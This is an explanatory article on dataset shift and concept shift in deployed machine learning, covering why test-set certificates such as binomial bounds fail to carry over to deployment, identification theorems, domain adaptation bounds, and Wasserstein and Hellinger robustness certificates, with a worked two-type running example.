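# Dataset shift and concept shift in deployed machine learning, and the limits of certifying a model on a fixed dataset

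## What a test-set certificate claims and how deployment data can differ

Dataset shift is a difference between the data developers tested a machine learning model on and the data it receives in use. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting examples rather than from hand-written rules. It takes a description of a case, such as a scan or an email, and returns a prediction. Developers usually test it on one fixed set of cases with known answers. They count the mistakes, fix what they can, and repeat until the count is low enough to release the model.

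A model's result on a test set is evidence about cases like those in the set. After release, the mix of cases can change, as when a hospital starts to admit older patients or spammers rewrite their messages to get past the filter. The right answer to the same case can also change, as when a mail provider decides that newsletters are spam. A change in the mix shows up in the incoming data, which anyone can inspect, but a change in the right answers may not show up until somebody supplies new ones.

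### Inputs, labels and risk

Let X be the input, everything the model receives about a case, and Y the label, the right answer for that case. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every pairing of input and label, so it covers both how common each kind of case is and which labels go with it. The conditional distribution P(Y|X) gives the probability of each label for a given input. It allows for inputs that don't determine the label, as when two patients with identical records differ in whether they have the disease.

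Loss is a number for how bad a prediction is, and a model's risk is its expected loss on a given distribution. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate, which is the probability that the model's answer differs from Y on a random case. Risk depends on both the model and the distribution, so the same model may have one risk on the source distribution, which produced the test data, and another on the target distribution, which supplies the cases in deployment. Developers can't calculate either risk exactly, because they don't have the whole distribution. They have only a sample, on which they can count the model's errors.

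### From a test score to a certificate

A certificate is a statement that a model's risk lies below a limit, with a stated probability and under stated assumptions. The simplest kind needs only an argument about coin tosses, which Langford (2005) gives in full in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*.

Take a finished model and m test cases that are independent draws from the source distribution. On each case the model errs with probability p, its unknown risk. The number of errors then behaves like the number of tails in m tosses of a biased coin, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of seeing k errors or fewer:

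P(at most k errors) = Σ C(m, j) p^j (1 − p)^(m − j), summed over j = 0, …, k

Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the m cases are the errors. The sum shrinks as p grows, because a model with a higher error rate is less likely to make so few errors. The upper limit is the largest p at which a result at least as good as the observed one still has a probability of at least δ, the accepted chance of being wrong. Larger values of p are excluded because they would make the observed result too unlikely.

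With zero errors the formula collapses to (1 − p)^m = δ. For 300 cases and δ = 0.05 the solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099. So a model that makes no mistake in 300 cases earns the certificate "risk at most 1%, with 95% confidence". A worse model might have had a lucky day, but a model with a risk of 2% would get through 300 cases unscathed in only about one test set out of 430. Langford also gives a shortcut for the zero-error case, ln(1/δ)/m, and because ln 20 is very nearly 3, statisticians know the 95% version as the rule of three: divide 3 by the number of cases. Errors push the limit up fast. Three errors in 300, an observed rate of 1%, give a limit of about 2.6%. (These limits are one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval splits the 5% between its ends, and for a clean run of 300 its upper end is 1.2%.)

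Clopper and Pearson introduced the method in *The use of confidence or fiducial limits* (1934), with charts for reading off the limits. Statisticians call the Clopper-Pearson interval "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution itself rather than an approximation. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) reports that some regulatory authorities insist on exact intervals because the true confidence level never drops below the stated one. This guarantee makes the interval somewhat wider. Langford argues against the usual alternative, the observed error rate plus or minus two standard deviations. If a model makes no errors on 300 test cases, that formula gives an interval of zero width, which would mean the true error rate is exactly zero.

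The 95% describes the procedure, not the particular model being certified. Clopper and Pearson defined it as the share of repeated samples in which the resulting statement about the true rate is correct. If a hundred teams each certify a model this way, up to five of the certificates will be false on average, even without a shift of any kind.

The argument holds only if developers commit to the model before they see the test cases; otherwise, its errors can't be treated as coin tosses. The cases must also be independent, so 300 scans from 30 patients do not count as 300 draws, and they must come from the distribution that the claim is about. Langford calls independent drawing from one distribution the "only unverifiable assumption" in the theory and adds that every result depends on it. In Langford's weather forecasting example, the assumption holds only roughly, and only for days that are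 well apart.

In exchange, the bound requires no knowledge of how the model works or how hard the task is, so a regulator can apply it to a black box. But its derivation doesn't use the target distribution. The bound carries over to deployment if the target and source distributions are the same, but otherwise the calculation gives no bound there, however many test cases were used.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

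Any joint distribution splits into two factors, and there are two ways to do it:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X, Y) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

The top line describes drawing an input and then its label, while the bottom line describes drawing a label and then an input with that label. Both factorizations are always mathematically valid. The standard types of dataset shift differ in which factor changes.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same (statisticians call an input a covariate). For example, the hospital might see more old patients, but a patient with a given record is as likely to be ill as before. Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. An outbreak might make pneumonia more common without changing how it looks on a scan. Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), so the same input now has a different right answer or different probabilities for the possible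 answers. When this happens over time, most writers call it concept drift.

Hidetoshi Shimodaira coined the term covariate shift for the title of a 2000 paper, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. The paper covers how to fit a statistical model when the observed inputs follow a different distribution from the population's, as in many sample surveys. If the model is too simple to match the truth, Shimodaira's method weights each observation by the ratio of the two densities at that input. If the model can match the truth, equal weights are best in large samples.

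*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) gave the wider field its name. It used "dataset shift" for any case in which the joint distribution of inputs and outputs differs between training and test. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) collected the definitions then in use, found that many contradicted one another, and proposed formal versions that much later work has adopted. It also separated the types of shift from their causes. One cause is a biased way of collecting examples, as when a bank never learns whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid. Another is a change of time or place between testing and use, and either cause can produce any type of shift.

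### The running example

Suppose the inputs come in two types. Type A makes up 90% of the test distribution, and the model is right on 98% of it. Type B makes up the other 10%, and the model is right on 70% of it. Accuracy is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 95.2%, so the risk is 4.8%. If the test set has 1,000 cases and the model errs on 48 of them, the binomial bound gives a 95% upper limit on the risk of about 6.1%.

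| Deployment data | Share of A | Right on A | Share of B | Right on B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the test data | 90% | 98% | 10% | 70% | 95.2% |
| Covariate shift | 50% | 98% | 50% | 70% | 84.0% |
| Concept shift in A | 90% | 78.8% | 10% | 70% | 77.9% |

In the covariate shift, the two types become equally common. The model's individual predictions and its accuracy on each type stay the same, but the risk rises to 16%, more than twice the certified limit. A different shift in the mixture could have lowered the risk. Accuracy would be 98% if every input were type A, and it cannot fall below 70% for any mixture of the two types.

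In the concept shift, the inputs stay the same. There are two possible labels, and the correct one flips for 20% of type A, independently of where the model errs. The model is now right on type A if it was right before and the label stayed (0.98 × 0.8), or if it was wrong before and the label flipped (0.02 × 0.2). Its accuracy on type A is therefore 78.8%, and its overall accuracy falls to 77.9%. Without independence, overall accuracy could range from 77.2%, if the flips avoided all the old errors, to 80.8%, if they covered all of them.

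The covariate shift is easy to spot because type B has gone from one case in ten to one in two. In the concept shift, the distribution of inputs is unchanged. The model computes its predictions and confidence scores from the inputs, so their distributions are unchanged too, and a monitoring tool that uses only inputs, predictions and confidence scores cannot detect the shift. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt (2021), in *Ensembling Shift Detectors*, left concept shift out of a large comparison of label-free detectors because detecting it requires labels from deployment.

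The example is easier than real life because it has only two kinds of input, and the test set contains plenty of both. Real inputs are so varied that the same one hardly ever appears twice. In the closing comments of the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Shai Ben-David concluded that the covariate shift assumption, that P(Y|X) stays the same, is "practically vacuous" on its own. If every label in one sample is 1 and every label in a later sample is 0, a single unchanging rule could still have produced both, provided the inputs came from different regions. The assumption therefore excludes almost nothing until someone adds another about how labels vary between neighbouring inputs, for instance that a linear function fits them well.

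### Rival names

The meanings of terms vary between papers. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift and global drift. These names cause little confusion because the definition stays the same. "Data drift" and "data shift" usually mean a change in P(X), often with no check on whether P(Y|X) also changed. Research on data streams uses "virtual drift" for a change in P(X) alone and "real drift" for a change in P(Y|X).

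"Concept drift" is the least consistently used of these terms. Many authors reserve it for changes in P(Y|X), but others use it for any change that makes a model less accurate. A 2012 survey by Moreno-Torres and colleagues found it used both for the whole field and for one part of it. The survey also found that Cieslak and Chawla had defined covariate shift as a change in which P(Y|X) does change, although the term usually means that P(Y|X) stays the same. Loose naming has continued despite efforts to standardize the terms. A blog post, *Dataset Shifts*, warns that a machine learning paper that claims to deal with covariate shift probably deals with some unspecified change in the inputs.

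One of the survey's illustrations of covariate shift is wrong, because it shows the best dividing line between two classes moving. Covariate shift leaves P(Y|X) unchanged, so the line should stay where it is. The rule with the fewest errors picks the more likely label for each input, which depends only on P(Y|X). The illustration moves the inputs of one class towards the other, and this changes P(Y|X).

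Anyone approving a model should ask which distribution a drift-detection tool compared, because a finding of "no drift" based only on inputs does not rule out concept shift.

### Why the direction of cause matters

Both factorisations are mathematically valid, but usually only one matches how the cases came about. Moreno-Torres and colleagues base their definitions on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. They give credit card fraud as an example of an input causing its label, on the grounds that the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. That example is debatable, since the card is stolen before the odd purchases are made.

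Causal direction matters because it suggests which distribution will stay the same when another changes. Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, gives the example of predicting a person's risk of lung cancer within five years from their smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but it does not change the risk for someone with given habits. P(Y|X) therefore stays the same, and the result is covariate shift. Storkey warns that when the label causes the input instead, a model of P(Y|X) can still predict very well in a stable world, but that record is no evidence that P(Y|X) will hold once the frequency of the labels changes.

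The share of a diagnostic test's alarms that are true depends heavily on how common the disease is. Suppose a test raises an alarm for 90% of people who have the disease (its sensitivity) and no alarm for 95% of those who do not (its specificity). If 10% of 10,000 people tested are ill, the test raises 900 true alarms and 450 false ones, so 67% of alarms are true. If the prevalence falls to 1%, it raises 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only 15% are true.

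The disease and the test have not changed, so P(X|Y) is the same and this is pure label shift. But the probability of illness given an alarm has dropped from 67% to 15%. That is a change in P(Y|X), so by the plain definition this is also concept shift. The overall error rate falls slightly, from 5.5% to 5.05%. A certificate that limits the error rate would therefore remain true while most alarms became false, so it matters which quantity the certificate limits. Developers can cause the same problem themselves, because they often discard examples of the common class to give a rare one more weight. On a test set with equal numbers of ill and well people, 95% of this test's alarms would be true.

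Moreno-Torres and colleagues avoid the double classification by defining concept shift more narrowly. Where the input causes the label, P(Y|X) must change while P(X) stays the same. Where the label causes the input, P(X|Y) must change while P(Y) stays the same. A fall in prevalence then counts only as label shift. Their definition also has odd results, as with MNIST, a standard collection of test images of handwritten digits. Volunteers wrote the digits on printed forms that told them which ones to write, so the label came first. *Dataset Shifts* points out that blurring or rotating those images therefore counts as concept shift under the narrow definition, although most people would still read a blurred 7 as a 7.

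The plain definition suits the holder of a certificate better, because any change in P(Y|X) can spoil predictions that used to be right, but the narrow one is more useful for choosing a remedy. Label shift is easy to correct if someone knows the new class proportions, and *Shift Happens* (2021) describes how to recompute each predicted probability by Bayes' theorem. In the example, the odds that an alarm is true start at 2 to 1. When the odds of illness in the population fall by a factor of eleven, from 1:9 to 1:99, the odds that an alarm is true fall to 2 to 11, a probability of about 15%. No such formula exists when the meaning of the labels has changed, because nobody knows in advance how the relationship between X and Y has altered.

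Label shift can also overlap with covariate shift. If the input determines the label with certainty, a change in the class proportions leaves both P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) unchanged, so it satisfies both definitions. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) avoids this overlap by reserving "covariate shift" for cases where P(X|Y) changes. The more serious difficulty is telling the two apart. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* studies how to estimate class proportions in a target population, and under its assumptions data alone cannot distinguish covariate shift from label shift. The choice matters because estimates that assume covariate shift tend to differ conspicuously from those that assume label shift, according to *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022). That paper recommends using causal knowledge to choose, and preferring methods for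 label shift if the class causes the features. This knowledge is not in the dataset, so it has to come from a domain expert such as a doctor or an engineer.

### Debugging on a fixed dataset

Developers use test sets to improve models as well as to score them. They run the model on labelled cases, look for a pattern in the errors, make a change (such as adding more examples of the type it handles badly, adjusting a setting or adding a special rule) and test again. Most models improve this way, but each step depends on the source distribution.

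The mix of inputs in a test set determines which errors can appear at all. Suppose a model always fails on one type of input, and that type makes up one case in 10,000. A test set of 1,000 cases will contain none of them about 90% of the time. The test then misses the failure, which is harmless only while such inputs remain rare in deployment.

The test distribution also affects which problem developers fix first. In the running example, suppose the developers have time for only one of two fixes. One raises accuracy on type A from 98% to 99.5%, and the other raises accuracy on type B from 70% to 80%. On the test distribution, the fix for A gains 1.35 percentage points and the fix for B gains 1.0, so a team that goes by test accuracy will choose the fix for A. If deployment data is half A and half B, that fix gains only 0.75 points, while the fix for B would have gained 5.

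Retesting also raises a statistical problem. The binomial bound requires that the model was final before anyone saw the test cases, so it does not apply to a score on cases that developers have already used to alter the model. A fresh test set from the same source restores the certificate for that source, but it still does not establish how the model will perform in deployment. A fix that helps on the source but harms performance on inputs the source rarely contains will pass the new test too.

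More rounds of debugging can do little against concept shift, because the labels that define an error are out of date. If the developers in the running example had continued until the model made no mistakes on type A or type B in the source distribution, it would still be right 82% of the time after 20% of the type A labels flipped.

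## Theory: what cannot be known without labels from deployment

No method can determine a model's accuracy in deployment from unlabelled inputs and the old labelled test set without an assumption about how labels relate to inputs in deployment, even with unlimited data of both kinds. Developers would like to do this because labels from deployment are often slow and expensive to collect, while unlabelled inputs arrive with every case the model handles.

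### Two worlds that produce the same data

The model in the running example could be deployed in either of two worlds. In the stable world, nothing has changed, and accuracy is still 95.2%. In the flipped world, the concept shift in type A has lowered accuracy to 77.9% without changing the inputs.

An estimator without target labels can use at most the full source distribution P(X, Y), the full target distribution of inputs P(X), and the model. These are identical in the two worlds, so a deterministic estimator returns the same accuracy estimate in both. The true accuracies differ by 17.3 points, so the estimate must be wrong by at least 8.6 points in one of the worlds. A randomized estimator does no better, because its estimates have the same distribution in both.

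The share of labels that flip, 20% of type A, is arbitrary. If every label flipped, accuracy would be 4.8%. With no limit on concept shift, the data are compatible with any accuracy from zero, if the new labels never match the model's answers, to 100%, if they always do.

### The identification theorem

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. A quantity is identifiable if the data and the assumptions leave only one possible value for it. They showed that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs if and only if the target P(Y|X) is also identifiable from them.

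One direction is immediate, because P(X) and P(Y|X) together determine the target distribution and therefore the accuracy of any model. For the other direction, suppose the labels are 0 and 1, and two different versions of P(Y|X), V and W, both fit the data. Garg and colleagues construct a classifier that answers 0 wherever label 1 is more likely under V than under W, and 1 wherever it is less likely. If label 1 has probability 0.9 at some input under V and 0.6 under W, the classifier answers 0 there and errs 90% of the time under V and 60% under W. The classifier errs more often under V at every input where V and W differ, so these differences can't cancel out in its overall accuracy.

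The word "arbitrary" is needed because a particular model's accuracy can stay the same when labels change, if as many of its wrong predictions become right as right ones become wrong. A model that chooses between two labels by tossing a fair coin, for example, is right half the time whatever the true labels are. But developers without target labels cannot tell whether their model is such a case.

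Therefore, no accuracy estimator works for every kind of shift. The diagnostic test from the label shift example shows why. It raises an alarm for 13.5% of the people tested when the prevalence is 10%. Suppose the alarm rate falls to 5.85% in deployment, and nobody knows who is ill.

If the cause is label shift, the prevalence must have fallen to 1%, so the error rate is 5.05% and 85% of alarms are false, as before. If the cause is covariate shift and the alarm is the only input, the probability of illness is still 67% for a person with an alarm and 1.2% for a person without one. The error rate is then 3.0%, and 33% of alarms are false. The data fit both explanations, so a method that estimates the error rate correctly under one will get it wrong under the other. Garg and colleagues prove the same for inputs that follow two overlapping bell curves, where the two assumptions give different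 error rates for every classifier.

### The domain adaptation bound

An upper limit on the target error might still be possible where an exact value is not. The best-known one comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. One of their examples is a spam filter that learned from one group's email and now has to serve a new user. For a model h from a set H of candidate rules with two possible answers, the bound is

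ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the model's risks on the source and the target. The divergence d(S, T) measures how far apart the two input distributions are, based on how often pairs of rules in H disagree. Half the divergence is the largest difference, over all such pairs, between their rate of disagreement on source inputs and their rate on target inputs. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, the smallest sum of source and target error that any single rule in H achieves.

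To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong about a target case, either h* is wrong too or the two rules disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on the target. That rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error, plus ½d, plus the source and target errors of h*, which add up to λ.

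Developers can estimate the source error from the labelled test set. They can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the estimated divergence. But λ includes the target error of h*, which developers cannot measure without target labels.

Concept shift enters the bound through the last term, λ. In the flipped world the inputs have not changed, so the divergence is zero. The labels differ between the source and the target on 18% of all cases (20% of the 90% that are type A), and any single rule gets each of those cases wrong in one or the other. So λ is at least 18%, and the bound is at least 22.8%, just above the true risk of 22.1%. In the stable world the source error and the divergence are the same, but λ could be close to zero.

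Ben-David and colleagues expect the difference in labelling to be small in practice, since users mostly agree about what is spam. That is reasonable for spam, but anyone who certifies a model on this basis is assuming that the difference is small, which is the claim that most needs evidence.

The bound is also loose. In the running example's covariate shift, where type B grows from 10% to 50% of cases, ½d can be as large as 40 points. The bound is then 44.8% plus λ, while the true risk is 16%. Estimating the divergence from samples adds an allowance, which under the published formula is 57 points for linear rules on nine measurements, with 10,000 inputs from each distribution and 95% confidence.

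### Could a cleverer method do better?

The bound holds for a model that learned from source data alone. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that no learning method can escape the bound by also using target inputs. The paper examines the assumptions of small divergence, small λ, and covariate shift.

The main construction is a row of closely spaced points on a line. The source consists of the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the target consists of the even-numbered points. The candidate rules cut the line at some threshold. Such rules can barely separate the two sets, so the divergence can be made arbitrarily small. No point belongs to both sets, so covariate shift holds whatever the target labels are. The even-numbered points might all have label 0 or all have label 1. A learner receives the same data in both cases, and its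 error rates in the two cases add up to 100%. So for every learner and every sample size, there is a labelling on which its error is at least 50% with probability at least one half.

A similar construction shows that covariate shift and a small λ aren't enough either if the divergence is large. A small divergence and a small λ are enough together, and also assuming covariate shift adds nothing. Ben-David and colleagues also describe two tasks that look identical without target labels, where reweighting the source data greatly improves the model in one and badly harms it in the other.

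In this setting, certifying a finished model is no easier than training one. A model that always answers 0 has a target risk of 0% if the even points are labeled 0 and 100% if they are labeled 1.

Real labels rarely alternate from one point to the next, but ruling out such cases with stronger assumptions removes only part of the difficulty. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner show that even under very strong assumptions, including that some simple rule fits the target perfectly, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. They also prove that under such assumptions, in some settings, most of these examples can be unlabelled target inputs, which are cheap to collect.

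### What unlabelled inputs settle, and what the missing labels cost

Bounds based on divergence don't explain why many models do well on data quite unlike their source data. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) instead assumes that some set of features (quantities computed from the input) meets three conditions: the features keep all the information needed to classify source cases, they place every target input near a source input, and source and target inputs that they place near each other have the same best label. The first condition can be tested with labelled source data and the second with unlabelled target inputs, but the third can be tested only with target labels.

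Suppose every ill patient in a hospital's test data was scanned on scanner 1 and every well patient on scanner 2. A model could predict illness from a shadow on the scan or from the scanner's mark, and either feature would give perfect results on the test data. If deployment adds a scanner 3, unlabelled scans are enough to reject the mark as a feature, because the new scanner's mark never appears in the test data. If instead patients with shadows are now scanned on scanner 2 and those without on scanner 1, both features take familiar values but give opposite predictions for every patient. Unlabelled scans cannot show which feature is right, however many there are, but a single reliable diagnosis can if one of the two is known to be right.

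Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that unlabelled target inputs are enough when every set of features that passes the two testable requirements also passes the untestable one. Otherwise, any learner fails on some labelling that fits the same data. To get within ε of the best possible error, it is then enough to have a number of target labels that grows with 1/ε² and with the complexity of the collection of features considered.

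*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studies a more demanding guarantee. A prediction set is a list of plausible labels that a model returns instead of a single answer. The guarantee is that, for each class separately, the list contains the true label at least 90% of the time. A model that always lists every label meets this requirement but is useless, so the lists should also be short. The paper constructs two worlds with identical observable data and proves that any label-free method that meets the guarantee in both must return longer lists than necessary in one of them.

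Their remedy is an audit with labelled target cases. Each case gets a score for each class, lower for a better match, and a class goes on the list if its score is below that class's threshold. With few labelled cases, the safest threshold is the highest score seen among true members of the class. It is too low only if all m labelled members fell in the best-matching 90% of the class, which has probability 0.9^m, the same zero-error formula that underlies the rule of three. To cover 60 classes at once with 95% confidence, the method limits each class's failure probability to 0.05/120, and 0.9^m first drops below that at m = 74.

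That comes to 4,440 labelled cases, which is only enough to make a finite threshold possible. On a dataset of 60 human actions, the audit's lists were 4.4 times as long with 79 labels per class as those from ordinary thresholds without the high-confidence guarantee, and still 2.25 times as long with 149. For K classes and thresholds accurate to within ε, the total number of labels grows in proportion to K log K / ε², so halving ε quadruples the number of labels needed. Rare classes require more labelling still, because if one case in 1,000 belongs to a class, finding 74 of them takes about 74,000 randomly chosen cases.

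Certifying overall risk takes far fewer labels. The binomial bound applies to labelled deployment cases as it does to a test set, and 300 random cases without an error still give an upper limit of 1% on the error rate, however many classes there are.

### Are shifts in practice kinder than this?

The impossibility proofs use labels chosen to make the method fail, but real labels are usually less adversarial. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, note that worst-case labels would give an accuracy of exactly 0%, which hardly ever happens. If real shifts follow regular patterns, an estimator that relies on those patterns might do well.

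Average thresholded confidence, which Garg and colleagues introduced alongside their theorem, is an estimator of this kind. It finds the confidence threshold below which the share of source cases equals the model's source error rate, then estimates the target error as the share of target cases below the same threshold. In the running example, 4.8% of source cases would lie below the threshold. If 16% of target cases did, the estimated target accuracy would be 84%.

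In experiments, the method's accuracy estimates were off by an average of only 0.8 points for re-collected versions of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and 2.7 points for satellite images from a different period or region. The estimates were worse when the classes contained kinds of object absent from training, with average errors of 6.6 to 18.3 points across four datasets. In the flipped world, the method would estimate an accuracy of 95.2%, because the confidence scores there are the same as before.

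A certificate must not understate the model's error under the shift at hand, so a small average error in the estimator is also not enough. Rosenfeld and Garg tested several estimators on 11 image datasets. For models trained in the usual ways, average thresholded confidence predicted an error at least as high as the true one in only 30% of cases. An estimator equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the error would do so in about half.

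The paper's own method aims to give an upper limit on the target error. It trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on target inputs. The limit is the source error plus the gap between the critic's two rates of disagreement, plus an allowance for sampling. It held in 98.9% of the same cases, though it was further from the true error on average (15.0 points, against 6.7 for average thresholded confidence). It relies on the assumption that the true labels produce no larger a gap than the critic. As the paper points out, this is equivalent to assuming that the limit holds, apart from sampling error, so confirming it requires target labels.

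The method also assumes a single labelling rule for source and target, which excludes concept shift. In the flipped world the inputs have not changed, so any critic disagrees with the model equally often on source and target, and the gap is zero. The method would put the risk at no more than 4.8% plus the sampling allowance, but the true risk is 22.1%.

All this evidence about the critic comes from images, which are a favourable case because people mostly agree about what a photograph shows, whoever took it. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that changes in P(Y|X) are common in tables of records, because tables leave out variables that affect the outcome. If wages differ between regions and the table doesn't record the region, two people with identical entries can have different chances of a high income. Hospital records and loan applications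 are also tables, so success on photographs is weak evidence about them.

Models with higher source accuracy usually have higher target accuracy too. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed on synthetic and real data that noisy data and irrelevant features can reverse this relationship. A team that chose the model with the best test score would then tend to get worse accuracy in deployment.

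### Assumptions that restore identification

Target risk is identifiable under covariate shift if the source covers every kind of input found in the target. It is also identifiable under label shift if no class's input distribution is a weighted combination of the others'. Both assumptions have more general versions. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) generalizes label shift by letting the class proportions change by a different amount in each group of people. If the model's error rates within each class and group stay the same, its target risk can be calculated from those rates, the group sizes and the new class proportions. Only the error rates require labels, which can come from the source.

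Lang and Liu (2025), in *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift*, also let the inputs within each class change, as when the symptoms of known diseases changed after COVID-19. They prove that the target distribution is still identifiable if the probability of each input changes by the same factor in every class and some technical conditions hold. A new strain that altered the symptoms of only one disease would break the same-factor assumption.

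Unlabelled data can sometimes refute these assumptions but cannot confirm them. The diagnostic test raises an alarm for 5% of well people and 90% of ill ones, so under label shift its alarm rate must be between those figures. A rate of 3% would rule out label shift. A rate of 5.85% is compatible with label shift, covariate shift and many kinds of concept shift. For covariate shift, unlabelled inputs can show whether the source contains cases like the new ones, but not whether those cases still have the same labels. Checking the labels requires either a sample of them from the target or someone who knows how they come about.

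Papers don't always state the assumption in a form that anyone could check. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) tries to estimate the accuracy of image classifiers under covariate shift, which it describes as a setting where the list of classes stays the same. That condition doesn't rule out the flipped world, which has the same classes.

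## Theory: certificates that allow for a stated amount or kind of shift

A certificate can extend to deployment if it states how the target may differ from the source. Some certificates assume a limit on the amount of shift. They bound the risk on the worst distribution within a given distance of the source. Such a certificate can cover every kind of shift, including concept shift, but somebody has to supply the distance. Other methods assume one kind of shift, usually covariate shift or label shift, and correct the source results for it. Their answers are much more precise, but wrong if the shift is of another kind.

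### Worst-case risk within a distance

In distributionally robust optimisation, developers look for the model with the lowest worst-case risk over a whole set of distributions, the uncertainty set, instead of the lowest risk on one distribution. The idea goes back to a 1958 paper by Scarf on inventory management. The usual uncertainty set is a ball, which contains every distribution Q whose distance from the source P is at most some radius ρ. To certify a finished model, it is enough to bound its worst-case risk over the ball:

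R(ρ) = max of E_Q[loss] over all Q with distance(Q, P) ≤ ρ

If the target lies in the ball, its risk is at most R(ρ).

The choice of distance determines which shifts count as small. The Wasserstein distance measures how far cases have to move, and the Hellinger distance measures how much their probabilities change. A slight blur on every photograph is a small shift by Wasserstein distance, but it can be the largest possible shift by Hellinger distance, because the source may contain no blurred photographs. Doubling the share of a rare and very unusual type of patient is a small shift by Hellinger distance but can be a large one by Wasserstein distance. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives an example of a decision that is robust for one uncertainty set but less robust than the ordinary, non-robust decision under another. A claim that a model is "robust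 to distribution shift" therefore means little without the distance and the radius.

### The Wasserstein certificate

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest average cost of moving cases from one until they match the other, like the work of reshaping one pile of earth into another. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, built a certificate on it, typically with the squared distance between two inputs as the cost c of moving one to the other. Nobody can try out every distribution in the ball, so they use an exact reformulation:

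R(ρ) = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_P[φ_γ(Z)] }, where φ_γ(z₀) = max over z of { loss(z) − γ c(z, z₀) }

Suppose an adversary can move each source case z₀ to a place z where the model's loss is higher, but incurs a penalty of γ per unit of transport cost. Then φ_γ(z₀) is the highest loss the adversary can reach after subtracting the penalty. For example, suppose the transport cost is squared distance and the loss rises by 0.5 for each unit that an input moves. A radius of 0.01 lets every input move by 0.1 (since 0.1² = 0.01). The adversary's best move is 0.25/γ units, which raises the loss by 0.0625/γ after subtracting the penalty. The sum 0.01γ + 0.0625/γ is smallest at γ = 2.5, where it equals 0.05, so no shift within this radius can raise the expected loss by more than 0.05.

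The reformulation replaces a search over distributions with a separate search for each case. Each search must find the true maximum, because a lower peak would understate the risk. If the slope of the loss changes gradually enough and the penalty γ is high enough, the adversary's objective has a single peak, which a simple uphill search can find. A high penalty corresponds to a small radius, so the method is practical only for small to moderate shifts. Finding the worst move is NP-hard for networks built from ReLUs, a very common component whose slope changes abruptly, so Sinha and colleagues use a smooth substitute. The method also doesn't apply directly to the error rate, because the loss then jumps from 0 to 1 wherever the model's answer changes.

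Sinha and colleagues used their method to train a small network on the MNIST digits, and it reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary test images. The condition for a single peak held for 98% of the training images. The certificates they plotted stayed above the worst-case loss on test data, but left out the allowance for sampling error. They warn that the full bounds "may be too large" for practical use where security is critical.

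These experiments treat examples with different labels as infinitely far apart. Any shift that changes the class proportions, however slightly, is therefore infinitely large, and no certificate covers it. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses formal verification of the network to prove a limit on how fast the loss can change. Its certificate still assumes covariate shift and takes the radius as given.

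### The Hellinger certificate

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, avoid the smoothness requirement by changing the distance. The Hellinger distance H between P and Q satisfies

H² = 1 − Σ √(P(z) Q(z)), summed over all pairs z of input and label

(with an integral in place of the sum for continuous inputs). It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no case in common. For a model with error rate ε on the source, the error rate on any distribution within distance ρ is at most

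ε + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²) √(ε(1 − ε)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2ε)

as long as ρ² ≤ 1 − √ε. A model with a 5% error rate gets a certificate of 12.9% at distance 0.1 and 36.9% at distance 0.3.

Weber and colleagues represent each distribution as a vector of length 1 whose entries are the square roots of its probabilities. The inner product of two such vectors is 1 − H², so the Hellinger distance H determines the angle between them. The proof uses the vectors for P and Q and a third vector, which is the vector for P multiplied by the loss. The matrix of inner products among these three vectors can't have a negative determinant, which limits the inner product of the third vector with the one for Q. Another standard inequality turns that into a limit on the expected loss under Q. The proof doesn't depend on the model's internal structure. For a general bounded loss, it needs only the mean and variance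 of the loss on the source and the largest possible loss.

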